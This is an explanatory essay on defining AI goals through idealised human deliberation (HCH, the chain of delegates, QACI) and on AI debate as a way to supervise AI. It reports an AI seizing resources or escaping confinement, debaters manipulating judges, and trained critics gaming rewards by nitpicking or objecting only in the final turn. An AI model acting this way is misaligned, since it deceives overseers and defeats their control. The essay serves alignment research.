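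One reply warned that blackmail could let a distant attacker take control of many kinds of AI, including those with no indirect goal, if their designers hadn't prepared for it. Another expected the simulated researchers to refuse to bargain with anyone until they understood bargaining. That would be wise, but isolation alone would not protect them, because a threat can work on anyone who predicts that someone will carry it out, even if no message arrives.

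### Whether the AI could predict the verdict

Christiano admitted that an AI could not understand the exact form of U, but thought it could have well-founded beliefs about what U favours. People can already tell that the simulated community would probably condemn torture. An AI that reasons as well as people do should be able to reach the same conclusion.

A reader of *formalizing value extrapolation* tested this argument with a modified definition of H. It replaces the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the scans that nobody can feasibly turn back into them. The new definition begins by searching all possible scans for the ones that match the code. It still identifies the same person, and we still know that this person would condemn torture. But an AI that has only the formula can't work this out, because it can't recover the scans. So we can't safely assume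 that an AI can draw every conclusion that we can.

Christiano replied that the AI could notice how well people predict one another, then borrow their methods or simply ask them. The reader doubted that an early AI would have enough computing power to build a usable model of a person, and asked how anyone would answer its questions when nobody can formalize "torture". The doubt about computing power looks dated, because today's language models contain a great deal of information about what people think of torture. Connecting that information to the formula is harder. The AI has to conclude that the H in its goal resembles the people it has read about, and the hash shows that it may not be able to infer this from the formula alone.

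An AI that can't predict U could still do harm. More computers and more energy help with almost any goal, so the AI has reason to acquire them before it has any idea what U favours. Some readers worried that it would take over the world's resources just to work out its own goal, and destroy what people value in the process. Another replied that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over would also see that it should do so gently. But it could see the first without the second, because resources are obviously useful for nearly any goal, while the case for gentleness depends on what the simulated people would say.

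### A tree of people with an hour each

Christiano's next design, HCH, doesn't require a mind that thinks for ten thousand years. The name is short for "humans consulting HCH", and the definition is recursive. A person has a short time, perhaps an hour, to answer a question, and can send smaller questions to copies of themselves. Each copy gets the same amount of time and can send still smaller questions to further copies.

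Suppose the question is whether the city should approve the flood plan, each person may ask two sub-questions, and the tree stops after three levels. It might look like this:

- **Should the city approve the plan?** Yes, if it moves the generators to the roofs first.
  - **Will the pumps keep running in a serious flood?** No, because the water would reach the generators.
    - **How high will the water rise?** 4.2 metres.
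    - **How high are the generators?** 3.1 metres.
  - **Could the city fix this cheaply?** Yes, for about $2 million.
    - **Could the roofs hold the generators?** Yes.
    - **What would it cost to move them?** About $2 million.

Seven copies of the engineer have each worked for an hour, and those on the bottom level never needed to see the whole plan. If each person asks ten questions and there are six levels below the top, the tree contains 1,111,111 people. Each thinks for at most an hour, but together they do almost 127 years of non-stop thinking.

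The inputs are a person, a question and the rules of the tree, and the output is the top person's answer. The rules must include a depth limit. Without one, each person could pass the question to a copy and repeat the copy's answer. The definition would then require only that the answer equal itself, so any answer would satisfy it. If each person instead gave the opposite of the copy's answer, no answer would satisfy the definition.

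HCH also doesn't specify who the person is. For an exact mathematical definition, developers could use H from the 2012 design, but they would then have to find H from brain scans. In practice, they can use a real engineer and a clock, because people can act out a small tree. An AI can then learn from the answers that real people give in an hour, which makes HCH much easier to predict than a community that has spent ten thousand years with an infinite computer. Developers can check small parts of a tree with a million people, though not its verdict.

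The drawback is that every thought has to fit into a message. The engineer might need to live with a problem for months before the right answer seemed obvious, but no copy has that long. The copies can also fail to ask about something important. In the tree above, nobody asked what the levees would do to the village downstream, so the verdict could be wrong even if every answer was correct.

The AI whose goal is at stake is not in the tree, which removes the most direct way for it to influence the verdict. But a large enough tree can carry out any calculation, including one that works like a dangerous AI, while each copy performs and sees only one small, harmless-looking step. So HCH needs rules about what the copies may ask one another, and the basic definition has none.

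### A chain of delegates

By 2021 Christiano had come to prefer a design built around real people and the next day of their lives. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about how to get an AI to report what it knows when camera footage is misleading. An appendix assumes that researchers have solved this problem for plain factual questions, and discusses how they could then use honest answers to give an AI its goal.

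Asking "How good will the world be in a thousand years?" won't work, because the honest answer may involve ideas that nobody has yet. So the engineer answers something much easier. The AI is considering many possible actions, and each leads to a slightly different engineer tomorrow. In the report's example, one of these future selves got fed and the other missed a meal, perhaps because the AI locked a door or left it open. The engineer asks the AI factual questions about what happened to each of them, and picks a favourite to hand the decision to. The process then goes as follows:

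1. Today's engineer picks a favourite among all the possible delegates. Call this person H₁.
2. H₁ picks a favourite in the same way, and that person becomes H₂. Because H₁ lives in the future, the AI has to predict the choice.
3. The process repeats for a very long time.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

If each delegate hands over to the next after a day, a thousand years of deliberation takes about 365,000 delegates. Most would be the previous delegate a day older, but an engineer who is dying or thinks someone else is wiser can choose another person or even a machine. Only later delegates who understand the far future have to judge it.

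The deliberation produces an opinion about an action. In the earlier *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considered having an AI maximize how good an action would seem after reflection, instead of how good the resulting world would seem. This might let developers leave some hard questions about decision-making to the AI, but he was not sure it was a satisfactory replacement.

Christiano and colleagues list four assumptions in addition to honest answers:

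- The AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AIs provide the basics and mostly wait for humans to work out what is good.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable.

The AI only has to see that future people will want to be alive and have resources when they make up their minds, which it can do without predicting a philosophy from the year 3000. Christiano and colleagues compare it with an equally smart rival that wants power for its own ends. The rival already has to reason about a long chain of future copies of itself, each gathering resources for later ones. An AI that works for people can use much of the same reasoning, but also has to learn what people mean by "safe" and how they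 want to change. If no AI can plan that far ahead, the one that works for people doesn't need to either.

This is a good but incomplete answer to the predictability objection. Someone asked Christiano about chains that lead into worlds the AI considers unlikely. A power-seeking AI only has to understand the futures it expects, so it may be bad at predicting people in unlikely ones. Christiano replied that he wanted delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist, partly because very alien humans would be hard to predict and might behave strangely.

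The same person asked why the last delegate, busy with a life of their own, would have any opinion about what the AI should do today. The AI could copy the delegate into a simulation and explain the situation, but then the copy would know it was in a simulation. Christiano preferred to ask delegates only about their own futures. If the AI finds that it can't give them what they want, it takes this as a sign that it should have acted differently earlier, and considers another path.

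That works when the delegates are unaware that their AI has done badly. But suppose a delegate in the year 2400 realises that the AI made a terrible mistake in 2030. If the delegate says so, the AI will choose a path on which that delegate never exists. A selfish delegate might therefore pretend to be happy. Christiano didn't think the strongest version of the idea could overcome this problem, and he had no clear solution.

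Much of the chain is also deliberately left undefined. The future is uncertain, so delegates would have to choose between probability distributions over people, and someone would have to decide how to combine the views of everyone the process might have picked. Small mistakes could also add up, though Christiano and colleagues observe that ordinary life has the same weakness, since people's choices today affect who they become tomorrow. To stop the AI from making people easy to please, they want the person who judges a world to be separate from the people living in it, and they have another proposal for dealing with manipulation too subtle for anyone to notice.

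When asked why he had changed designs, Christiano gave several reasons. His main concern was that an AI able to gain power might not be able to reason about the abstract number in the 2012 definition. He also worried that the definition's hypothetical people were so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. And he wanted a goal that depended only on questions researchers could realistically train an AI to answer honestly, which probably excludes questions about enormous calculations. The new design lacks the exact formula of the old one, and the 2021 report presents the chain as a rough illustration.

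### The same day with a different question

Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval or QACI, tries to keep an exact formula without first building a model of someone's brain. Suppose the engineer receives a file of random data on Monday and saves another file on Tuesday. Call Monday's file the question and Tuesday's the answer. The AI's goal then refers to what Tuesday's file would have contained if Monday's had contained something else:

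A(q) = the answer that the engineer would have saved if the question had been q

The random data serve only as a label. A long random file is very unlikely to exist anywhere else, which should help an AI find the right place in the world. The formula then replaces the random data with a real question, such as "What should an AI aim for?"

A day is not long enough to answer that, but the engineer can spend it writing notes. The formula can use those notes as the next question, so A(A(q)) is what the engineer writes on the second day. A thousand years would take about 365,000 such days, as in the chain of delegates, but here the same engineer starts every day on the same Monday, no older, and knows about the earlier days only from the notes. The engineer could also send out several questions at once, which would make the process resemble HCH. The final answer is a goal for the AI, written in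 mathematics.

Leake wanted to avoid using mathematics to work out who the user is and what they value, because it is hard to know whether such a calculation would pick out the part of the user's mind that we care about. QACI deals only with two files and what happens between them, so it doesn't have to examine the engineer's mind.

Even finding the files is difficult, because a formula can't refer directly to a physical object. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a function that splits the world into the file and everything else. It also needs a way to put different data where the file was, and a way to find the corresponding file in the changed world. There are very many rules for doing this, but nearly all are useless, and the sketch says they would return "garbage" in the immense majority of cases. For example, a rule could find Tuesday's file by looking for the exact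 text that the engineer saved. It would work in the real world, but would return the same text or nothing when the question changed. The hope is that the good rules agree often enough to stand out from the rest.

In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in full and believe they have filled in most of the critical details. Orthogonal's plan also needs an AI that can take any formal goal and choose actions that achieve it, as does the 2012 definition. Developers train today's language models on examples and rewards, so they can't simply give one a formula and expect it to pursue that formula.

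QACI has a good answer to the objection that the AI could influence the people in its goal, as long as the interval ends before anyone switches the AI on. The real AI then can't reach the engineer, although the engineer could still imagine it or describe it in the notes. However, Monday's file contains random data in reality, so an engineer who opens the file and finds a sensible question, or pages of notes in their own style, can conclude at once that this is not the real Monday. Christiano's worry about people who know that they are hypothetical therefore applies here too, even though the office is familiar.

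### Precision against predictability

| | How exact it is | Whether an AI could predict the verdict | What it is like for the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 definition | A formula, with a gap for programs that never finish | Hard, because the AI must connect a remote calculation with people it knows | One mind alone with an unlimited computer |
| HCH | Exact once someone fixes the person, the time and the depth | Easier for small trees, which real people can act out | A normal hour, as one of perhaps a million copies |
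| Chain of delegates | Rough, and full of words such as "favourite" | Broad predictions may be enough, if the AI answers honestly | Close to ordinary life |
| QACI | A formula, if it can pick out the right files | One familiar day at a time, but over very many days | A normal day, with strong evidence that it isn't real |

The 2012 definition is exact because it isolates its people from the real world, so that a fixed calculation determines everything that happens to them. This isolation also makes their lives strange and their verdict hard to predict. The chain of delegates keeps people in the real world, where an AI knows what to expect, but it has to describe them in words that nobody has defined. QACI is an attempt to describe an ordinary day with an exact formula, and the hard part becomes finding the files.

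For the city, predictability seems more important than precision. A perfectly precise formula is little use if the AI can't tell whether it favours flooding the lowest streets, whereas even a rough description would rule that out if the AI understood it. The usual argument for precision is that a very capable AI might exploit any loose wording, but the 2012 formula is loose too, because H can do anything with the computer.

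All four designs also face an objection to defining what people value by any deliberation. We can already list ways the engineer might go wrong, such as growing bitter after years alone or giving in to social pressure from the copies, so we must be judging the deliberation by some other standard, even if we can't state it in full. A defender of the designs can reply that they only need a goal good enough to be safe, which is all Christiano claimed for his first one. But a defender who says this concedes that a formula for the deliberation isn't enough, and that its designers also have to choose conditions under which they would expect the engineer to stay sane.

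## Conditions that change where a deliberation ends

The city could carry out the instruction "Think about the flood plan for a thousand years" in many ways. Someone has to pick the resident, stock the library, and decide whether the resident has company and when the thinking ends. These choices may matter, because there are reasons to doubt that every sensible arrangement would produce the same verdict.

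### Who thinks, and in what state

The city's engineer and a pensioner on the lowest street might still disagree about buyouts after a thousand years of deliberation. One person might also reach different verdicts depending on their state when they began deliberating. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the popular view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. This view has been something like his best guess, but he doubts that it can supply one authoritative standard.

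Carlsmith imagines a robot whose single goal, making paperclips, is written in one slot in its memory. Programmers can make the robot smarter without changing the slot, and know that its goal is still the same. People have no such slot. Their desires, habits and intuitions are tangled together, and the point of the deliberation is to turn them into a clear set of values. So nobody has that set in advance to check whether the deliberation went wrong.

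The engineer might resent the mayor, want the mayor's favourite plan to fail, and wish not to feel this way. Designers would probably remove the spite and keep the wish. Carlsmith questions this choice, since both are desires and it isn't obvious that a desire about another desire deserves more authority. The city could let the engineer decide which traits to keep, but the engineer may be torn about that too. Asking an improved engineer to decide is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. The improved engineer's later approval is also weak evidence that the process was good, because a successfully brainwashed engineer would approve as well.

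Even the deliberator's mood at the start could change the verdict. An engineer whose own street flooded last month could start the deliberation frightened or wait until the fear has passed. Researchers could run an experiment to measure how much the fear changes the verdict, but they couldn't determine from it whether the fear is a bias or reflects something that calm people have failed to grasp.

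### What they learn, and in what order

More information often improves a choice. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Cases like this lead some philosophers to define what is good for a person as what that person would want with full information. For the same reason, the city would want its resident to know that the generators are in the basements.

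Full information is a much stronger requirement, though. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable, and Connie Rosati published a similar objection the following year. According to *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011), the objection is that a fully informed person would have to know what every possible life is like from the inside. Comparing those lives would mean holding conflicting points of view at the same time, which nobody can do.

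The resident could try living the lives one after another, first as a homeowner who loses a house to the levee, then as a shopkeeper whose shop it protects. But a shopkeeper who remembers losing a house isn't an ordinary shopkeeper. If the resident instead forgets each life before starting the next, the resident can consider each one fairly, but someone then has to weigh the separate verdicts.

Defenders can reply that this demands too much precision. In an online discussion of Sobel's argument, one participant observed that anyone can judge a day reading a good book to be better than a day being beaten by angry baboons, without having lived through both. That seems right for easy comparisons. But defenders who make this reply give up on full information, so the city has to write its own reading list and defend what it leaves out.

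Rosati also argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, according to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. The informed self may be too different from the actual person for its wishes to matter. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's wish to tackle a hard problem has little to do with what would be good for the labourer.

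In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, a person's good is what their informed self would want the actual person to want. This helps if the informed self means well and knows how to adjust its advice. But as Shemmer points out, requiring it to be benevolent makes the definition circular, because being benevolent means promoting the person's good. Shemmer also imagines an informed self who converts to a religion and wants the original person to follow. The facts permit the conversion but don't require it. If in year 400 the city's resident adopts a faith that holds rivers sacred, without getting any fact wrong, it is hard to see why the city must obey the resident.

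Rosati also objects that a person's fully informed self reflects their current motives, and so can't tell them what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals for themselves are among their motives. This helps someone with clear ideals, but not an engineer who is torn between two conflicting ideals.

The order in which a person reads things could matter as much as what they read. A reader of Armstrong's work on drifting values suggested that a hundred heartwarming stories might make someone care more about others, while a hundred stories of people treating each other badly might make them care less. Nobody can hold everything in mind at once, so whoever chooses the order has some influence over the person's conclusions. Carlsmith thinks the order might make a lasting difference even if the person eventually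 reads everything.

His example of a troublesome book is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns that the novel would do the same to them regards it as brainwashing, but would regard it as an insight after reading it. The city could find out what the novel does by giving it to some residents and not to others, but it would still have to decide whether to put the novel on the shelf.

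### Alone or in company

Isolating people while they deliberate protects them from anyone who might trick them, but it also means that no outsider can notice if they go wrong. Armstrong once observed that everyone would see the flaws in a proposal to lock AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years. People are more willing to accept the same proposal when it involves a simulation, even though a simulation could be stranger than the house. Armstrong wasn't sure how he would react to knowing that his emotions and tiredness could be adjusted.

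Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, replied that a person thinking alone for even a few years would probably go crazy, so the urgent problem is how to set up a group. A sane group might spend its first years working out how to guard against later drift. But a group that starts with a bully, or with no way to settle arguments, could fall apart before it fixes its rules. Another participant proposed simulating a pleasant town for a few years, with at least thirty people and ideally a few hundred, including the researchers' friends and families.

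Unfamiliar surroundings can mislead a person who feels perfectly well. The novelist R. Scott Bakker uses the term "crash space" for situations in which people's mental shortcuts seem to fit but no longer work. The engineer, for example, has learned to trust colleagues who remember past conversations, but that habit might lead the engineer badly astray among copies whose memories someone can edit. Dai answered that real life may soon become just as alien, and that a carefully designed virtual town could then distort people's thinking less.

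Psychologists and anthropologists could settle much of this by studying what isolation does to people, how groups of different sizes behave, and which rules keep groups from splitting into factions. Their studies would cover years, though, rather than a millennium. Armstrong wanted both professions involved in planning any such simulation.

### How far small steps can go

In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) describes what might happen if he could keep turning himself into the person he wanted to be. He starts out wanting to be more altruistic. His next self resolves to care equally about all humans, and more about animals. A later self sees no good reason to favour humans over other sentient creatures. Sentience then seems too vague a boundary, so he extends his concern to everything alive. The boundary of life is vague too, so he decides to value all worthwhile things, including art,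 and soon finds worth in everything. The seventh Armstrong notices that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, and decides that the most moral act is to destroy all life.

Several readers objected that this is bad reasoning. They argued that a vague boundary is still a boundary, and that an Armstrong who became cleverer at each step should notice it. Armstrong told one reader to substitute their own example of drift. The following example contains no mistake in logic.

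Suppose the resident at first wants to keep the whole city dry, but each century considers becoming someone who cares a little more about the wild river. The resident scores plans out of 100. A plan that gives the river exactly the share of the city that the resident wants scores 100, and any other plan loses points for the gap:

Points lost = (share given − share wanted)² ÷ 100, with both shares in per cent

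The first resident wants to give the river nothing. A successor who gave it 10% would carry a penalty of 10² ÷ 100 = 1 point. A deeper appreciation of nature seems worth that penalty, so the resident accepts the change. The successor then judges the next step from 10%, so a move to 20% again carries a penalty of one point.

| Century | Share for the river | Points lost, as the previous resident scores it | Points lost, as the first resident scores it |
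|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 25 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 | 100 |

Ten residents have each approved the loss of a single point, and the city is under water.

The scores follow a measure of distance that came up in the discussion of *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, another of Armstrong's posts. If U and V are two sets of values, the distance from U to V is

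d(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U)

Here E_U(U) is how well things are expected to go, judged by U, when someone with values U is in charge. E_V(U) is the same expectation, also judged by U, when someone with values V is in charge. The difference is what U's supporters lose by handing over control. The participant who proposed the measure acknowledged that real people don't have such tidy scores.

*Values determined by "stopping" properties* recommends tying the process to its starting point and penalizing it for moving too far away. If the city capped the first resident's loss at 20 points, the deliberation would have to stop at 40%, where the resident loses 16. One reader of Armstrong's earlier post suggested limiting the process to two or three steps instead.

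Both safeguards also protect bad starting values. Another reader pictured an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to give black people rights because women would be next. A third compared the worry to that of children who foresee that as adults they will care more about work and less about play, and who treat growing up as a problem to solve. On this view, the first resident should not reject the last one's conclusion without having followed the arguments.

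Armstrong gives no weight to the fact that his seventh self started out as him. Torture could probably make him accept any values at all, and that wouldn't make them his. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the seventh self chose every step, but it shows that descent from the original person isn't enough to give a verdict authority. The numbers in the table would be the same whether the last resident had gained wisdom or lost it, so the size of the limit is a value judgement. Someone confident that murder is wrong has more reason to set a tight limit than someone who has no idea what to think about the wild river.

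### When the thinking stops

Many proposals end the deliberation when the person no longer wants to change. *Values determined by “stopping” properties* objects that such rules are local, meaning they test only the final state and ignore the starting point and the route. People in a pleasant stupor pass the test because they don't want to wake up. So do digital minds that have outsourced so much of their thinking for efficiency that nobody is left to object.

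Armstrong illustrates the danger with a game in which two players keep undercutting each other. A version of the traveller's dilemma works in much the same way. Each player names a whole number of euros from 0 to 100. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets €2 extra. They start at 100 and take turns changing their numbers until neither wants to move. The first player drops to 99 and gets €101. The second, now getting €99, drops to 98 and gets €100. Every move earns the mover one euro, but the game stops at 1 and 0, where the players together receive €2 instead of the €200 they started with.

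One commenter replied that a society that alternated forever between stupor and mindless efficiency would be just as bad, so stability isn't what makes the stupor bad. That is true, but the stopping rule is the reason the city would obey the people in the stupor. Armstrong's own test is that people should be able to tell now that a good outcome is at least acceptable. Someone who believes in objective moral truth may reject this test, because the truth might horrify us at first.

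A fixed time limit is a less demanding stopping rule, and deliberators can't meet it early by ceasing to think. But any length is arbitrary. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step for a thousand years each, then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. He feels he can always build a better process than the last one. This is a serious problem if the process has to define what is right, but it matters less if the process only has to be wiser than an existing institution such as a city council.

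How long a deliberation can safely run depends on the task. Armstrong contrasts a copy of himself thinking about morality for ten thousand years with ten copies who each spend a week on ten theorems. The ten copies have little opportunity to change their values and a clear result to deliver. An hour is probably enough to establish where the generators are, and it is too short to change anyone's character.

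### Combining several people's verdicts

Even if a hundred residents all deliberate well, the city needs a rule for turning their conclusions into one decision. Suppose they finish with these firm preferences:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Levees | Wetland | Buyouts |
| 35 | Buyouts | Wetland | Levees |
| 25 | Wetland | Buyouts | Levees |

The city's choice depends on the voting rule, even when nobody changes their mind. If the plan with the most first choices wins, the city builds levees. If the city holds a runoff between the top two, the wetland's supporters switch to buyouts, which beat levees by 60 to 40. If it compares the plans in pairs, the wetland wins, beating levees by 60 to 40 and buyouts by 65 to 35.

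Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, handles disagreement more cautiously. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a very advanced AI that would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast, and understood themselves perfectly. But it would act only to the extent that most people, improved in this way, would want the same things. Here, 60 residents put levees last, so the AI might rule out levees and leave the rest to the city. The river will keep rising while the city decides, so this caution is risky even though it seems sensible. The requirement is also vague, because "most" could mean 51% or 95%.

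The city can't determine which rule is fair by gathering more facts about its residents. But it can eliminate some rules, because people who disagree about voting systems can still agree to reject one that leaves everyone worse off.

### What agreement would show

The defence of the chain of delegates also applies here, because ordinary life has the same weakness. Carlsmith describes meeting someone who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moving to Delaware with them, and ending up with new books, new friends and new values. Refusing to deliberate is a risk too, because the city would then act on whatever its residents happen to think this week. Some drift is therefore unavoidable, but a person whose values drift in ordinary life usually has neighbours whose values don't, and rarely gets to decide what an AI will do with everyone's city.

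One reader of Carlsmith suggested going slowly, making small improvements and having people approve each one after the previous one has taken effect, beginning with obvious ones such as removing the threat of a catastrophe. The first few steps should work well, because a rested engineer who has read the documents is a better judge than an exhausted one who hasn't. The hard choices return once the obvious improvements run out, and the drowned city shows that approving each step isn't enough when nobody compares the end with the beginning.

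The most useful reply is that different deliberations might agree. Another participant suggested running copies of a person from slightly different starting states, for periods ranging from a week to ten thousand years, and revealing how far the copies agreed before revealing what they concluded. Nobody knows whether they would agree. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists rival views of the future, including one that moral reflection will reliably drive intelligent life towards one particular goal and another that the long-run outcome depends on early events.

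Agreement would be hard to interpret because it could come from the procedure rather than the people. Armstrong imagined ten trillion starting points that lead to only a thousand endpoints, and took this as a sign that the process was deciding the result more than the people were. A commenter disagreed, because most searches for a best answer have far fewer good endpoints than starting points. Varying the procedure as well as the people would help show which is responsible. If residents always choose the wetland when they read in one order and levees when they read in another, their agreement comes from the reading order the librarian chose.

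Even agreement across procedures would not prove the verdict correct. The philosopher David Enoch compares idealisation to checking the batteries in a watch. We check them because the watch is meant to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no such reason to check. Independent agreement is therefore evidence on a question of fact, such as the height of the water. Where the deliberation defines the right answer, agreement shows only that the designers' arbitrary choices made no difference, which is still useful to know.

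Another of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that trusting in agreement can be risky. Someone with no firm views has little to lose by deferring to a long deliberation, but someone with strong convictions could give up a cause worth fighting for and get an arbitrary result. Such a person might let the deliberation settle only the questions they are unsure about.

Partial agreement may be enough for some purposes. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, however much they disagreed about everything else. Similarly, if every idealised version of an engineer would refuse to flood a village downstream, a city can rule out flooding it without knowing which version is right.

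The city could start with twenty groups of residents who each spend two weeks on the plan. It could randomly assign the reading order, group size and discussion length, and stop worrying about any of these that made no difference, at least over two weeks. It would still have to decide whether people in the downstream village may take part.

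## What a debate judge is told to reward

A debate could give the city a verdict in an afternoon, without anyone having to deliberate for a thousand years. But someone has to tell the judge how to decide which debater to reward, and training will push both AIs towards whatever earns the reward. Researchers have mostly written this part of the specification in ordinary English, as an instruction to the judge and some rules of argument.

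### The instruction of 2018

Irving and colleagues tell the judge to reward "the most useful true thing". A judge can easily understand this instruction and still not know how to follow it. If the engineer could tell which statements about the flood plan were true, the city would have little need for a debate. The rules of argument are meant to help, and Irving and colleagues explain some of them with a question about where to go on holiday.

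Alice recommends Alaska to a traveller, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. Each debater should pursue its single best line of argument, so neither brings up the beaches. A debater who abandons that line loses, as Alice would if she switched to Hawaii.

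One flaw is enough to lose, even if the debater also made nine good points. Human debating contests instead penalize speakers who leave any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find their rule unnatural. An engineer moved by a story about a flooded school might still believe the debater who told it, even after the opponent had shown that the debater misled everyone about the pumps.

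A debater can also answer "nobody knows", and the judge should reward this if the debater can justify it. Without this rule, questions too hard to answer would produce misleading answers that look like any other answer. But debate is useless if "nobody knows" always wins. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) has judges give probabilities, so a confused judge can answer 50%. It adds that, in the worst case, judges could decide only when one side has positively proved its answer, though this would give up some of debate's power.

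Finally, both debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules never force an AI to defend something false.

### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Irving and colleagues hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. If it is, the best strategy for both debaters should be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a lie would let the opponent win.

A good reason for this hope is that a lie has to fit the facts around it. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. Each may reveal one pixel. Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice draws a thin rectangle and points out that grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of it, but there is none. Bob needs another lie to explain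 this, and eventually he makes a claim that a single pixel disproves. When they played informally, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge if the players knew the game. However, few arguments about levees can be settled by checking a single fact in this way.

The judge must also accept the refutation. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood starts with an advantage. AI judges can also be hard to persuade, even of a correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to say whether solutions to maths problems were correct, and it learned to do this accurately. But it made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing a weaker AI judge of the correct verdict.

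### Demski's objection

Abram Demski was willing to grant that misleading arguments are harder to make than to expose. He still doubted that debate would work, because he couldn't find a way of judging that gave the debaters the right incentives.

Suppose the two AIs disagree about the total cost of the flood plan, which has 1,024 items. One says $92 million and the other says $91 million. The engineer can only add two numbers at a time. Ideally, each AI would split the list in half and state a total for each half. They must disagree about at least one of those totals, so they would split that half again. After nine splits, only two items would be left, and the engineer could add them.

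Nothing in the instruction makes the AIs do this. If the engineer just picks the answer that seems more likely, a debater gains little by splitting the list. Early in training, both AIs make many false claims, so catching one in a lie is poor evidence that the other has the right total. Late in training, the AI that answers first is usually right because it can take the best answer. The engineer learns to trust it and ignore objections, so it could then start lying without losing.

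High-school debates often treat any unanswered claim as established, which rewards whoever speaks last. Demski also considered a rule that the first AI to say something recognisably false loses. This rule encourages silence rather than honesty. An AI that says "$92 million" and refuses to elaborate gives its opponent nothing to attack, while an AI that splits the list makes two more claims that might be wrong.

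Christiano replied with a rule that depends on how much of the debate is left. If no time remains, the judge makes a best guess. If time remains, the judge assumes that the debater could have defended any unchallenged statement for the rest of the debate. An AI that justifies its total therefore beats one that refuses to. If the justification is false, the opponent can challenge it, and the rest of the debate is then only about the challenged claim.

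This answers the example, because silence no longer wins. But Christiano conceded that the assumption is false early in training, and that nobody knows how much a judge should infer from a claim's ability to survive, say, five more rounds. He didn't think imprecision on this point was the main obstacle in practice. After reading OpenAI's full rules, Demski said they were what he had needed, though they didn't resolve all his confusions.

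Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, preferred to let the judge give an honest opinion and to assign "yes" to one AI and "no" to the other. The engineer then has no reason to trust whoever spoke first, and Demski agreed that this greatly reduced his concerns. However, one AI must then defend a falsehood, which the 2018 design avoided. Assigning sides also works best when someone can list the possible answers in advance. The city can assign sides on whether to approve the plan, but not so easily on what to build instead.

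### A contest to manipulate the judge

Buhl and colleagues wrote a safety case, a structured argument that an AI trained by debate would be safe. In a comment on it, Steven Byrnes doubted that two debaters much more capable than people would convey subtle truths to the judge. He thought they would compete to manipulate the judge, and he also expected them to talk someone into releasing them from confinement.

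One of the safety case's co-authors replied that they were also unsure, and wanted to see what happened as models got better at debating. Their reason for hope was that an AI debate narrows to a single claim. A speaker in a human debate can bury a manipulative argument among many others, but in an AI debate the opponent can pick it out, and the speaker loses the whole debate because of it.

This is a reasonable reply to crude manipulation, but the judge has to recognise the manipulation once the opponent has pointed it out. Irving and colleagues made a similar argument about an AI that tries to take control of the judge's mind. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to be enough, so if statements are short, the opponent has time to warn the judge. But one short sentence can be enough to slant a judge's view. "There is a one-in-seven chance of this flood over thirty years" is true, and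 an opponent who calls it manipulative may look unreasonable.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Byrnes expects little time to pass between the first AIs that can really help with alignment research and AIs that are radically superhuman. The safety case assumes a system that isn't extremely superhuman. Debate could work for the system in the safety case and fail for the one Byrnes has in mind.

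A more general argument is that people's ability to recognise good arguments has only been tested against arguments from other people. Early search engines ranked pages by how often they contained a word such as "omelet", which worked until advertisers filled their pages with such words. An AI that searches much harder than any person for statements that people rate highly may likewise find ones that only look good. Defenders of debate accept that it would eventually fail, but hope it will first help researchers find something better.

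Training can override a model's instructions to be honest. Kenton and colleagues told one critic to be an "Honest Broker", who confirms correct solutions and objects only to serious flaws. They told another to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Both received more reward when the judge rejected the solution, and after training both behaved the same way, attacking and nitpicking. The instructions given to debaters may therefore matter much less than those given to the judge, though results from present-day models don't settle what superhuman debaters would do.

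The order of speaking matters too. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes training runs on maths problems in which one critic learned to agree with a solution at first and then denounce it in the last turn, when nobody could reply. The researchers suggest making both sides give their final statements at the same time, or penalizing the critic heavily if the other side shows that an objection was spurious. They don't know whether such changes will produce a robust set of rules or whether a new trick will follow each one.

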